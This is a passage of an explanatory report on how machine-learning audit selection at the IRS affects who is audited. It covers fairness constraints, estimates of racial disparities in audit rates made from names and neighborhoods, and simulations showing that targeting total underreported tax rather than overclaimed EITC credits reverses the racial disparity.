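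There was a good reason to expect equalized odds to help. Suppose a group has n people, of whom m have errors, and the agency audits a share β of the people with errors and a share α of the rest. The number of audits is βm + α(n − m). For two groups of the same size with m₁ and m₂ errors, the second group therefore gets

(β − α)(m₂ − m₁)

more audits than the first. If the agency is more likely to audit people with errors than people without them, the group with more errors gets more audits. Since error rates rose with income, audit rates should have risen too. Equal true positive rates lead to the same result under a further condition about how accurate the audits are in each group.

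The first three rules failed in practice. The researchers imposed them during training, using a standard method that makes a model's yes-or-no predictions satisfy a rule across all the training data. The predictions did satisfy the rules, and the model with equal audit rates flagged between 34.8 and 36.8 percent of returns in every income group. But the budget covered only 0.644 percent of returns, or about one in 55 of those the model would flag. The rule equalized the share of returns flagged in each group, but not the share with the very highest scores, which were the ones selected for audit. In the test data, this model selected essentially nobody with an income above about $47,000.

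The rule on true positive rates failed in the same way. In training, the model flagged at least 97.9 percent of the erroneous returns in every group. With the budget applied to new returns, the share of erroneous returns selected for audit ranged from 0.9 percent in one group to 3.4 percent in another. The training method guarantees its result only on average over the training data, so some departure from the rule on new returns was likely even without a budget.

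These two rules on true positives also greatly reduced the amount of money that audits found. The average was about $600 per audit under one rule and $470 under the other, compared with $2,700 for the unconstrained classifier. The researchers had trained the constrained models on smaller samples because the method is slow, but this does not explain the loss, because an unconstrained forest trained on a sample of the same size found $3.19 billion.

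Black and colleagues also tried applying the rules after training, by giving each group its own cutoff for a positive prediction. Moving a cutoff changes the decision on borderline returns but does not affect the most confident predictions, which are the only ones an agency with a small budget will audit. When the rule required either equal audit rates or equal true positive rates, the list of selected returns did not change.

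Monotonicity worked because the researchers applied it to the audits themselves. They solved an optimization problem that chose audits with the highest total probability of error, subject to the budget and to the condition

r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r₁₀,

where r₁ is the audit rate in the lowest income group and r₁₀ the rate in the highest. The solution audited the fourth group and every group above it at the same rate. The classifier's scores favored the fourth group, and the only way to audit more people there was to audit at least as many in each higher group. This cost just $50 million in lost adjustments and half a percentage point in the no-change rate. However, only 1 percent of the resulting audits matched the oracle's. The classifier was now auditing high-income people, but still not the ones with the largest errors. Regression produced nearly the same upward slope with no rule at all, and found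 more than three times as much money.

Later research still studies rules for the selected group itself. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) looks for scoring weights that make the top-ranked candidates satisfy a rule about group shares. Earlier algorithms become very slow on large datasets. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to tied scores and saves time by treating candidates from the same groups as interchangeable.

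Even a rule applied at the right stage can fail if it depends on something the agency has to predict. An agency can enforce monotonicity exactly because income is printed on the return, but a rule about true positive rates requires knowing who has made an error, which the agency cannot see. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) illustrates the problem with a two-person example. In tax terms, suppose the agency has one audit to assign and predicts adjustments of $4,000 for the first person and $6,000 for the second. It gives them audit probabilities of 60 and 40 percent so that the expected adjustment is $2,400 for each. If the first prediction is correct but the second person's true error is $9,000, the expected adjustments are actually $2,400 and $3,600, so they are no longer equal. In this example, the gap disappears only if the predictions are correct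 or are all wrong by the same proportion.

### How far the US result can be trusted

The simulation by Henderson and colleagues comes closest to repeating the experiment. Each year, their programs chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 random audits and received the outcomes only after a delay. A regression forest that always picked the highest predicted adjustments found $43.6 million in total, compared with $12.7 million for random selection. The people it chose also had higher incomes than those chosen by linear discriminant analysis. The methods that found the most money tended to select people with incomes above $1 million, as well as some with total incomes under $200,000 who had reported more than $200,000 on their business or farm forms. A rule based on total income alone could miss this second group.

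The regression forest's no-change rate was 36.5 percent, well above the 23.3 percent in the earlier table. The forest chose nearly ten times as large a share of the available returns, so it had to go much further down its ranking, which probably explains some of the difference. The study supports the link between predicting dollars and auditing higher incomes, but it is not independent evidence, because the two studies share several researchers and use random audits from the same program, with five years in common.

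Neither study tested the IRS's actual system. Black and colleagues had no access to the agency's exact models or full procedures, and its tools have also changed since then. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a survey of AI at the Treasury and the IRS, describes machine-learning models that flag individual returns for possible audit. The results from 2010 to 2014 show what can happen when an agency changes its target, but they do not establish which taxpayers the IRS's models favor in 2026.

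*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) used other enforcement data to show that the random audits miss sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns. According to Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*, the evasion that random audits detect falls to extremely low levels among the top 0.1 percent, people with incomes above $1.7 million. Even the oracle misses this evasion, because its "true" errors are whatever the auditors found. Better data would probably shift a dollar-based ranking further toward the highest incomes, but that would raise more money only if the IRS also had examiners able to find what the random audits missed.

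The experiment also depends on counting audits rather than their cost, since ranking returns by adjustment per dollar of cost sends most audits back to people with low incomes. *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* (Caspi, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) still gives a theoretical reason to predict amounts. In its model, an agency maximizing social welfare needs to know the average revenue and costs it expects from auditing each type of return, and how those amounts vary with the importance society gives to each taxpayer's money. The probability of an error matters only through its effect on those quantities. The model also includes the taxpayer's costs and the effect of audits on future reporting, so it does not support ranking by the expected adjustment alone.

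### Evidence from other countries

Studies outside the United States test parts of the argument, mostly for different taxes. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2025) found in *Refining public policies with machine learning* that replacing the least promising 10 percent of audits in Italy with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 39 percent and the amount taxpayers actually paid back by 29 percent. This supports the claim that predicting amounts can raise revenue. It also shows that "size" can mean either the evasion detected or the money collected, because an agency may never collect the full adjustment.

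An experiment in Senegal compared tax inspectors' judgment with a risk score for selecting firms to audit. Inspectors chose half of the audits, and most of the rest were selected using the score. The score measured inconsistencies between a firm's declarations and other records, and figures that were unusual compared with those of similar firms. It did not predict how much tax was missing. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the firms inspectors chose had revenues 50 to 80 percent larger than those selected using the score. In the later analysis, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), audits selected using the score detected 47 percent less evasion than those inspectors chose.

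This looks like the American result, since scoring returns for suspicious features led to smaller cases than searching for large sums. But inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose, and the score did worse where the government had little outside data about a firm. The researchers estimate that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Changing what a model predicts may do little for an agency that lacks the data to predict the new target.

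In Pakistan, evasion can be so common that its likelihood is almost useless for choosing whom to audit. *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2024) cites a three-year program of random audits that found evasion at 80 percent of firms. Their later paper, *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (2025), also questions the use of expected adjustment, because ranking taxpayers by the money an audit recovers immediately did worse than ranking them by the audit's effect on taxes paid in later years.

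The American income pattern may not hold in other countries either. Best, Shah and Waseem (2021) studied random audits of Pakistani firms that file value-added tax returns. Evaded tax exceeded reported tax among the smallest three quarters of firms, but was 7 percent of reported tax among the largest quarter. A model that ranked these firms by evasion as a share of reported tax would send auditors mainly to small businesses. One that ranked them by the amount evaded could still favor large ones, since 7 percent of a large firm's reported tax can be more than the total tax a small firm owes.

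## Estimating audit rates by race when race is not recorded

Researchers can compare audit rates by income because every tax return reports it. Returns do not report race, and researchers are not allowed to link these Treasury records to the Census Bureau's data on individuals' race, according to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). Elzayn and colleagues (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) therefore had to estimate the difference in audit rates by race. They calculated the probability that each filer was Black, then combined those probabilities with IRS audit records.

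The quantity they wanted is the audit disparity,

D = Pr(audit | Black) − Pr(audit | not Black).

D is a raw difference between two groups. It does not compare people who filed identical returns, so D could be large even if the IRS treated identical returns the same way. "Not Black" covers everyone else, including people who report being Hispanic or multiracial.

### Estimating race from names and neighborhoods

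The first step uses a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts from the share of the population that is Black and adjusts it according to a person's first name, surname and neighborhood. If F, S and G stand for these three facts, B for Black and N for not Black, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(B | F, S, G) = Pr(F | B) Pr(S | B) Pr(G | B) Pr(B) / T,

where T is the numerator plus the same product for people who are not Black, Pr(F | N) Pr(S | N) Pr(G | N) Pr(N).

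Suppose 12 percent of filers are Black, so the odds that a filer is Black are 12 to 88, or about 0.14. One filer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, and her surname is twice as common. Black people are four times as likely as others to live in her neighborhood. Multiplying the odds by 3, 2 and 4 raises them to about 3.3, which is a probability of 77 percent.

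Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if first name, surname and neighborhood are independent among people of the same race. Among Black people, for instance, a surname must not help predict where someone lives. That is unlikely to be exactly true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. If the surname in this example added no information about race once the neighborhood was known, the correct probability would be 62 percent. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a remedy proposed by Greengard and Gelman, who use state voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

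Elzayn and colleagues took data on race by first name from mortgage applications, by surname from the 2010 census, and by neighborhood from a Census Bureau survey. They defined neighborhoods as census block groups, which typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. They had all three kinds of data for 73 percent of returns and used whatever they had for the rest. For joint returns, they estimated the race of the primary filer only.

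The method gave 77 percent of filers a probability of being Black of 10 percent or less, and 4.4 percent of filers a probability of 90 percent or more. The average probability was 12.2 percent, the same as the Census Bureau's estimate of the Black share of the population.

The audit study used each taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black, where many researchers would choose a cutoff and label everyone above it Black. In a sample of North Carolina taxpayers whose race was known, a 50 percent cutoff would have missed 32 percent of Black taxpayers, and 35 percent of the people it labeled Black would not have been Black.

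### Two estimates from the same probabilities

Let b be a filer's estimated probability of being Black, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not. The first estimator, which the paper calls probabilistic, counts each filer as partly Black and partly not. The estimated audit rates are

Black: Σ bY / Σ b

Not Black: Σ (1 − b)Y / Σ (1 − b),

and the estimated disparity is the difference between them. The second estimator, which the paper calls linear, fits a straight line to the audits,

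Y = α + βb + error.

The slope β is the predicted difference in audit rates between someone who is certainly Black and someone who is certainly not.

Here is an invented example with four filers.

| Filer | Probability of being Black | Audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | No |
| 3 | 0.2 | No |
| 4 | 0.1 | No |

The probabilities add up to 2, so the weighting method treats the group as two Black filers and two others. It assigns 0.9 of the one audit to the Black filers and 0.1 to the others. The audit rates are 0.9/2 = 0.45 and 0.1/2 = 0.05, a disparity of 0.40.

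For the regression, the average probability is 0.5 and the average audit rate is 0.25. The slope is the sum of (Y − 0.25)(b − 0.5), which is 0.40, divided by the sum of (b − 0.5)², which is 0.50. The estimated disparity is therefore 0.80, twice the first estimate.

The two results are always related in a simple way:

weighting estimate = regression estimate × Var(b) / [b̄(1 − b̄)],

where b̄ is the average probability. In the example, the multiplier is 0.125/0.25, or one half. If names and neighborhoods revealed race perfectly, every b would be 0 or 1, the multiplier would be 1, and the estimates would agree. The less they reveal, the further apart the estimates are. In the tax data the multiplier was about 0.6.

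The multiplier is never negative, so the two estimators cannot give opposite answers about which group has the higher audit rate. Their agreement on this is therefore not evidence that the answer is correct.

### When the true gap lies between them

Elzayn and colleagues proved that, in a large sample with accurate probabilities, the errors in the two estimates are

weighting estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

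regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b),

where B is now 1 for a Black filer and 0 for anyone else. The true disparity lies between the estimates, with weighting giving the lower figure, if two conditions hold:

E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ≥ 0 and E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ≥ 0.

The first condition is that, on average, the IRS audits Black filers at least as often as non-Black filers with the same estimated probability of being Black. For filers with a probability of 0.5, the weighting method splits each audit equally between the two groups. If most of those audits actually went to Black filers, the method attributes some of them to non-Black filers and underestimates the disparity.

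The second condition is that, among people of the same race, the IRS on average audits those with a higher estimated probability of being Black (b) at least as often as those with a lower one. Suppose the IRS audits people in poor neighborhoods more, whatever their race, and those neighborhoods have more Black residents. Audits will then rise with b partly because of poverty, but the regression attributes the whole rise to race and so overestimates the disparity.

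There was reason to expect the first condition to hold because Black Americans have lower marriage rates, names and neighborhoods only partly reveal who is married, and unmarried EITC claimants may face a higher risk of audit. There was also reason to expect the second, because some research finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names have lower socioeconomic status, and audit rates fall as income rises over part of the income range.

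The result depends heavily on these conditions. An earlier method by Kallus, Mao and Zhou does not assume them, but when Elzayn and colleagues considered it for the audit data, its bounds were too wide to show even which group had the higher audit rate.

### The check against North Carolina voter records

North Carolina asks people for their race when they register to vote. Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million voter records to tax returns by name and address, covering 47 percent of the state's taxpayers. The tests of the two conditions used 1.61 million of these matches.

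Both covariances were positive, and the chance of seeing such results if they were really zero or negative was below 1 percent. The same was true among EITC claimants alone. Among people who did not claim the credit, the first covariance was positive, but the second was too close to zero for the researchers to tell its sign, so the regression estimate may not be an upper limit for that group.

The match also let the researchers compare audit rates directly, without estimating race. In the matched sample, the audit rate was 0.84 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others. After the researchers weighted the sample to resemble taxpayers nationally, the difference was 1.28 points. This is the study's best evidence about the direction of the disparity, because a flaw in the name-and-place method could not have produced it.

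The matched taxpayers may still not be representative of all taxpayers. They had registered to vote, and people who moved between filing a 2014 return and the end of 2020, when the voter file was dated, would have been harder to match. Weighting can correct for differences in traits such as sex and filing status, but not for differences in traits missing from the data.

Elzayn and colleagues repeated the covariance tests with 2023 voter records from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee. The results were similar, although the researchers could match only 23 to 39 percent of each state's taxpayers to voter records. These six states and the one tested earlier are all in the South, so the conditions remain untested in most of the country.

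### Audit rates for tax year 2014

The main analysis covered 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and about 780,000 operational audits. In each cell of this table, the first figure comes from weighting and the second from regression.

| Filers | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, others | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.24%, 1.71% | 0.43%, 0.36% | 0.81, 1.34 | 2.9, 4.7 |
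| EITC claimants | 2.99%, 3.73% | 1.04%, 0.85% | 1.95, 2.89 | 2.9, 4.4 |
| Everyone else | 0.40%, 0.47% | 0.30%, 0.29% | 0.10, 0.18 | 1.3, 1.6 |

The IRS audited between 12 and 17 of every 1,000 Black filers and about 4 of every 1,000 other filers. Black filers were roughly three to five times as likely to be audited.

The last row needs more caution than the others because of the failed test in North Carolina. Among matched taxpayers there who did not claim the EITC, the actual difference was 0.20 points, or 0.27 after weighting, both above the supposed upper limit of 0.18.

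Correspondence audits, which the IRS conducts by mail, accounted for 0.80 of the 0.81 points of disparity in the weighting estimate. The IRS selected Black and non-Black filers for field and office audits at about the same rate. About 70 percent of the disparity came from pre-refund audits, in which the taxpayer waits for the refund. Among EITC claimants, the Dependent Database, the IRS's automated selection program, accounted for 74 percent of audits and 78.5 percent of the disparity, so the other selection methods also produced a disparity.

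The IRS audited Black taxpayers more often throughout the income distribution, and the difference was largest at incomes low enough to qualify for the EITC. The study found similar disparities for tax years 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. It has no results for later returns, so its figures don't measure the disparity in 2026.

### How much the estimates depend on the method

With so many returns, sampling error was tiny, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the weighting estimate ran from 0.81 to 0.82 points. But that calculation treats the race probabilities as known exactly. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2024) shows that standard software understates uncertainty for this reason. When Elzayn and colleagues allowed for random error in the probabilities, the intervals widened to 0.73–0.91 points for weighting and 1.17–1.46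 points for regression.

These intervals account for random error but not for systematic bias in the probabilities. Elzayn and colleagues looked for this bias by estimating race in several other ways.

| How race was estimated | Disparity, all filers | Disparity, EITC claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.81 to 1.34 | 1.95 to 2.89 |
| Only filers with both names and a neighborhood | 0.81 to 1.27 | 2.14 to 3.00 |
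| Income and marital status added | 1.02 to 1.55 | 2.03 to 2.82 |
| Probabilities adjusted to match North Carolina self-reports | 0.77 to 1.62 | 1.84 to 3.48 |
| Neighborhood only | 0.70 to 1.74 | 1.62 to 3.50 |

The estimate in the last row does not require the independence assumption, because it uses only neighborhood to predict race. Its range is wider because neighborhood alone provides less information about race. Every version shows a substantial disparity, but the exact limits of 0.81 and 1.34 depend on the method.

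*Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) later compared BIFSG's results with tax data linked to records of race and ethnicity. It found that BIFSG overstates the probability that people who are not White are White, and that estimates based on BIFSG understate differences in the EITC between White and other taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues had already seen signs of a related problem in North Carolina, where BIFSG seemed to understate the probability that Black EITC claimants were Black. Adjusting for this, as in the fourth row of the table, mainly raised the upper limit.

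McCartan and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the audit study, warn that the usual ways of estimating disparities from race probabilities, including weighting, often give figures that are too low. In their test on North Carolina party registration, the most popular existing method put the difference between Black and White voters in Democratic registration at 16.8 percentage points, when the true figure was 54.6. The alternative they developed gave 48.8 points. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. They have applied it to the mortgage interest deduction, but their paper does not estimate audit rates.

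No method is reliable for every purpose. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) tested seven methods on 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race, using each to estimate racial differences in whether the loan came from a financial technology company. Some methods understated the differences, some overstated them, and some got the direction wrong. The alternative from McCartan and colleagues did well for White, Black and Hispanic borrowers but worse in comparisons involving Asian borrowers.

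This objection is less serious because the audit results don't rest on estimated race alone. Self-reported data from North Carolina show a disparity in the same direction, as does a 2024 working paper by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the working paper independently confirmed the disparity in a national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidized apartments. Because that group is narrow, the finding is better evidence that a disparity exists than of its size.

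### How much of the disparity lies among EITC claimants

Black filers' greater use of the EITC cannot fully explain racial differences in audits, as the disparity among EITC claimants is larger in percentage points than the disparity among all filers. Some observers had suggested this explanation. By the weighting estimate, 32 percent of Black filers claim the credit, compared with 17 percent of other filers, and the IRS audits claimants of every race more than most other people.

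To measure the contributions, Elzayn and colleagues divided the disparity into three parts: different audit rates among claimants, different audit rates among everyone else, and different rates of claiming the credit. Their preferred formula for the first part is

C_B(A_B − A) − C_N(A_N − A).

C_B and C_N are the shares of Black and non-Black filers who claim the EITC, A_B and A_N are the audit rates of Black and non-Black claimants, and A is the audit rate of all claimants. With the weighting estimates, the expression equals 0.324 × (2.99 − 1.44) − 0.173 × (1.04 − 1.44), or about 0.57 points, which is 70 percent of the 0.81-point total.

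The researchers also tried two other formulas. One multiplies the difference between A_B and A_N by the claim rate of Black filers, and the other multiplies it by the claim rate of all other filers.

| Claim rate used | Audit rates among claimants | Audit rates among everyone else | Rates of claiming the EITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own (preferred) | 70–73% | 7–9% | 20–21% |
| Black filers' | 78–83% | 7–8% | 10–14% |
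| Other filers' | 32–41% | 10% | 48–57% |

The shares vary so much because two of the causes multiply each other. Black filers are more likely to be claimants, and Black claimants are more likely to face an audit than other claimants. About 0.28 of the 0.81 points comes from the combination of these two differences, and each formula assigns that portion differently.

If the IRS had audited Black EITC claimants at the same rate as other claimants, and nothing else had changed, the disparity would have fallen from 0.81 to about 0.18 points. If Black filers had instead claimed the EITC only as often as other filers, with audit rates unchanged, it would have fallen to about 0.42 points. The two reductions add up to more than the entire disparity.

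A single percentage can therefore mislead. NYU Law's *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection*, which summarized the working paper, attributed nearly 80 percent of the disparity to differences among claimants, while the preferred figure in the later version is 70 to 73 percent. Even the lowest figure, 32 percent, is enough to rule out the idea that Black taxpayers are audited more only because more of them claim the credit. The most useful figures for the IRS are 78 to 83 percent, the share of the disparity that would disappear if it audited Black and other claimants at equal rates. They are the most useful because the agency can change how it selects claimants for audit but has little control over who qualifies for the credit.

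### Unmarried men who claim dependents

Among EITC claimants, the disparity was especially large for unmarried men claiming dependents. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), an account of the working paper, gives audit rates in this group of 7.73 percent for Black men and 3.46 percent for other men. Black men in this group were nearly 20 times as likely to be audited as non-Black EITC claimants who filed jointly with a spouse.

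The difference of more than four percentage points is about twice the weighting estimate for all claimants, but the ratio is lower, at 2.2 compared with 2.9. Unmarried men with dependents faced a high risk of audit whatever their race, and the Black men among them faced an even higher risk.

Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that differences in household composition explain much of the racial disparity in audit rates among claimants, although Black households are less likely to include a married couple. Black claimants were also audited at a higher rate among unmarried women and among joint filers. The researchers trace much of the disparity to the IRS's focus on overclaimed credits, and suggest that gaps in birth records may make Black fathers' claims harder to verify.

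## Overclaimed credits or all underreported tax: effects by race

Elzayn and colleagues tested whether the IRS audited Black EITC claimants more often because their returns were missing more tax. They then simulated an agency that always audited the same share of EITC claimants but changed what it looked for. The simulated agency audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others when it looked for overclaimed credits, but at a lower rate when it looked for all underreported tax.

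### Comparing claimants with similar errors

The researchers needed to know how often the IRS audited, say, Black claimants who had underreported about $5,000. Ordinary audits cannot answer this alone, because nobody knows how many unaudited returns had errors of that size. The random research audits supply the missing number. For each racial group and each band of underreporting, Bayes' rule gives

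audit rate in the band = overall audit rate × (share of audited returns in the band / share of all returns in the band).

Suppose the IRS audits 3 percent of a group. A fifth of those audits find errors between $4,000 and $5,000, while the random audits show that a tenth of the group made errors of that size. The audit rate for people with errors of that size is then 3 × 0.20/0.10, or 6 percent.

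Elzayn and colleagues sorted claimants into 11 bands by how much tax they had underreported, with one band for people who had underreported less than a dollar and ten of equal size for everyone else. Black claimants tended to make larger errors, but the IRS audited them more often than other claimants within every band, including the lowest. Larger errors therefore cannot explain the whole disparity.

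The comparison is inexact because an ordinary audit usually covers only a few items, so it can miss errors and put a return in too low a band. That would distort the result only if it happened more often to one racial group than to the other.

Most of the gap among claimants also remained after the researchers adjusted for income, business income, family type, number of dependents and use of a tax preparer together. It fell from 1.96 to 1.42 percentage points by the weighting estimate, and from 2.90 to 2.09 by regression.

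The IRS might also prioritize returns with an obvious problem, such as a child claimed by two people. Leaving out audits of duplicate claims reduced the weighting estimate only to 1.89 points. The researchers then trained models that each used a single piece of information, and found no signal that both predicted errors unusually well and pointed unusually often to Black claimants.

### How the simulations worked

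The simulations treated the randomly audited returns of EITC claimants for 2010 to 2014 as the whole population, weighting them to restore the true proportions. Because every return had been audited, the researchers knew the total error on each one and how much of it came from refundable credits.

The researchers built two oracles, one that ranked returns by total underreporting and one that ranked them by the amount of refundable credit overclaimed. Each selected the top 1.45 percent of claimants, matching the IRS's actual audit rate for this group in 2014. In the full population, that is about 410,000 audits a year.

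No agency knows the true amounts before an audit, so the researchers also trained two random forests to predict the same two dollar amounts. The forests used wages, other income, deductions, and flags for dependents who might not meet the rules. Most of this information was also available to the IRS's own selection systems. The forests did not use race, sex, age or location.

Testing a model on the same returns used to train it can make it look better than it is. To avoid this, the researchers randomly divided the returns into five parts, trained each forest on four parts, and used it to score the fifth. They repeated this until every return had a score from a forest trained without it. They chose settings such as the number and depth of the trees using only the training returns.

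Finally, they estimated audit rates by race from names and neighborhoods, as they had for the IRS's actual audits. They repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the data to measure how much the results might vary by chance.

### The same number of audits with a different target

This table gives the share of each group selected for audit, using the weighting estimate.

| How claimants are selected | Black claimants | Other claimants | Difference in points |
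|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 |
| Total underreporting, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |
| Total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| Credit overclaims, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 |
| Credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 |

(The paper also gives the actual rate for Black claimants as 2.99 percent, the figure in the earlier table.)

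In simulations, changing what the model predicts reversed the racial disparity in EITC audits. According to Stanford HAI, Black taxpayers filed 21 percent of EITC claims and received 43 percent of EITC audits. The simulated rates imply that they would receive about 41 percent if the IRS ranked returns by predicted credit overclaims, but about 6 percent if it ranked them by predicted total underreporting.

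Neither target produces equal audit rates for Black and other claimants. If the agency selected returns by predicted total underreporting, it would audit other claimants at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. The IRS's actual audits have a smaller disparity in the opposite direction. To audit both groups at similar rates, an agency would have to combine the targets or add a rule.

The oracle for total underreporting selected few Black claimants even though their errors tended to be larger. This happened because the IRS audits fewer than 1.5 percent of EITC returns, so ranking them by dollars selects only those with the largest errors. A group can have larger errors than others across most of the range and still account for few of the largest ones.

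The results also show that prediction errors alone did not cause Black claimants' higher audit rate. For each target, the oracle and the forest both audited the same group at a higher rate. Under the credit target, the gap was 1.08 points with the oracle, and the forest's prediction errors widened it to 1.75 points.

These conclusions don't depend on which method the researchers used to estimate race. When they used regression instead of weighting, the differences were −1.3 points for the total underreporting oracle and −1.9 points for the total underreporting forest, compared with +1.7 points for the credit oracle and +2.6 points for the credit forest.

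The random forest that predicted total underreporting also found more money, $4.1 billion a year compared with $2.3 billion for the one that predicted overclaimed credits. *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, a Procedurally Taxing blog post about the study, reports that the total underreporting model in the 2023 working paper found about twice as much as the IRS's actual audits. These amounts are recommended adjustments, before subtracting what taxpayers win on appeal or never pay.

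### Child claims and hidden business income

The two targets lead to different people because they lead to different mistakes. The next table describes the returns that each simulated selector chose.

| | Total underreporting, oracle | Total underreporting, predicted | Credit overclaims, oracle | Credit overclaims, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average underreporting | $22,578 | $10,164 | $9,595 | $5,952 |
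| Average credit overclaim | $3,909 | $2,174 | $8,191 | $5,144 |
| At least one dependent disallowed | 27.1% | 3.6% | 79.8% | 33.1% |
| Wrongly filed as head of household | 17.7% | 4.3% | 71.3% | 61.8% |
| Underreported business income | 85.7% | 83.9% | 27.0% | 31.4% |

The credit oracle typically selects returns like the cleaner's in the earlier example, which claim a child who may not qualify. Many of these taxpayers also filed as head of household, a status that gives lower tax rates to unmarried people who keep a home for a child or other dependent. Someone who loses the claim for a child can lose this status too.

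The total underreporting oracle typically selects someone more like the plumber, who left out business income. Some of these taxpayers earned far too much to qualify for the EITC but hid so much of their income that they appeared eligible.

The size of a credit limits how much a taxpayer can overclaim, but there is no such limit on the tax avoided by hiding income. Suppose a contractor earns $150,000 and reports $20,000. If he would have owed 30 percent of the missing $130,000 in income and self-employment taxes, he has avoided $39,000 in tax, and he may also have overclaimed a few thousand dollars in credits. A model that ranks returns by total underreporting would put him near the top if it could predict the error, while one that ranks them by credit overclaims would count only the few thousand dollars.

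In the random audits, the rates of these two kinds of error differed by race. In each cell below, the first figure comes from weighting and the second from regression.

| Share of EITC claimants | Black | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a dependent | 73.0%, 74.6% | 69.4%, 69.3% |
| Had at least one dependent disallowed | 26.6%, 30.8% | 16.3%, 15.4% |
| Wrongly filed as head of household | 33.5%, 39.1% | 19.3%, 17.8% |
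| Underreported any business income | 15.9%, 15.0% | 18.1%, 18.4% |
| Were in the top 10% for underreported business income | 1.03%, 0.66% | 1.97%, 2.06% |
| Were in the top 5% | 0.40%, 0.17% | 1.01%, 1.07% |
| Were in the top 1% | 0.05%, −0.01% | 0.21%, 0.23% |

Black claimants were only slightly more likely than others to claim a dependent, but considerably more likely to have an auditor disallow one. An agency that looks for large credit overclaims will therefore audit Black claimants more often, even if it doesn't consider race.

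The pattern for business income is different. Black and other claimants were almost equally likely to underreport some of it, but other claimants were more likely to underreport large amounts. By the weighting estimate, they were about twice as likely as Black claimants to be in the top 10 percent of underreported amounts and about four times as likely to be in the top 1 percent. The top 1 percent contains so few Black claimants that the regression gives a negative share, which is impossible and best read as close to zero.

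Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure and the eligibility rules both contribute to racial differences in errors over claiming children, though they did not set out to explain those differences. For example, a man who lives with his girlfriend and her daughter cannot claim the girl for the EITC, even if he pays most of the household's bills, because she is not related to him. If he married her mother, the girl would become his stepdaughter and could qualify. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, so this rule is likely to affect them more often. The researchers also cite evidence that Black children are more likely to live in families whose tax situation is complicated or ambiguous.

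The audit data record errors, not intentions, so these figures do not show that one group cheats more than another. They could also overstate the racial difference in errors in claiming children. If Black claimants more often lacked documents proving where a child lived, auditors may have rejected more of their valid claims. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that even random audits miss some underreporting, and that their results could be wrong if the audits measured errors less accurately for one racial group.

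### Whether the IRS was pursuing credit overclaims

The simulations show what would happen if audit selection targeted overclaimed credits, but they don't show that the IRS selected audits this way. Elzayn and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that it did.

According to a 2015 GAO report, the Dependent Database (DDb), the IRS's main program for selecting EITC audits, identifies taxpayers who are ineligible for refundable credits.

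The forest trained to predict credit overclaims also came close to the IRS's actual audit rates by race. It selected 2.84 percent of Black claimants and 1.09 percent of others, while the IRS audited 3.00 and 1.04 percent. On its own this is weak evidence, because many selection rules could produce similar rates.

Comparing the IRS's audits with predictions for the whole EITC population is more convincing. The researchers trained simpler versions of both random forests, each using its 40 most important variables, and used them to make predictions for the 2014 returns of all EITC claimants. The likelihood of an IRS audit was strongly associated with the predicted credit overclaim, and much less with predicted total underreporting. If the IRS had been trying to find as much missing tax as possible, the second association should have been stronger.

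This evidence is still indirect, because the IRS keeps its models confidential. Outsiders cannot check how much weight the agency gave to different errors or how its many audit programs worked together.

Another possible explanation is that the agency favors child claims because it can check them cheaply by mail, as NYU Law pointed out in its discussion of the working paper. An agency that ranked returns by revenue per dollar of audit cost could end up doing much the same audits as one that deliberately looked for credit overclaims.

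Two results suggest that a reluctance to audit business returns does not fully explain the racial disparity in audits. Elzayn and colleagues reran the simulations with the share of audits going to returns with substantial business income fixed at its actual level. Targeting total underreporting then selected more Black claimants than it did without this constraint, but still fewer than the credit target or the IRS's actual practice. The IRS also audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants within each type of return. The rates were 3.02 and 1.04 percent among claimants without substantial business income, and 1.58 and 0.89 percent among those with it.

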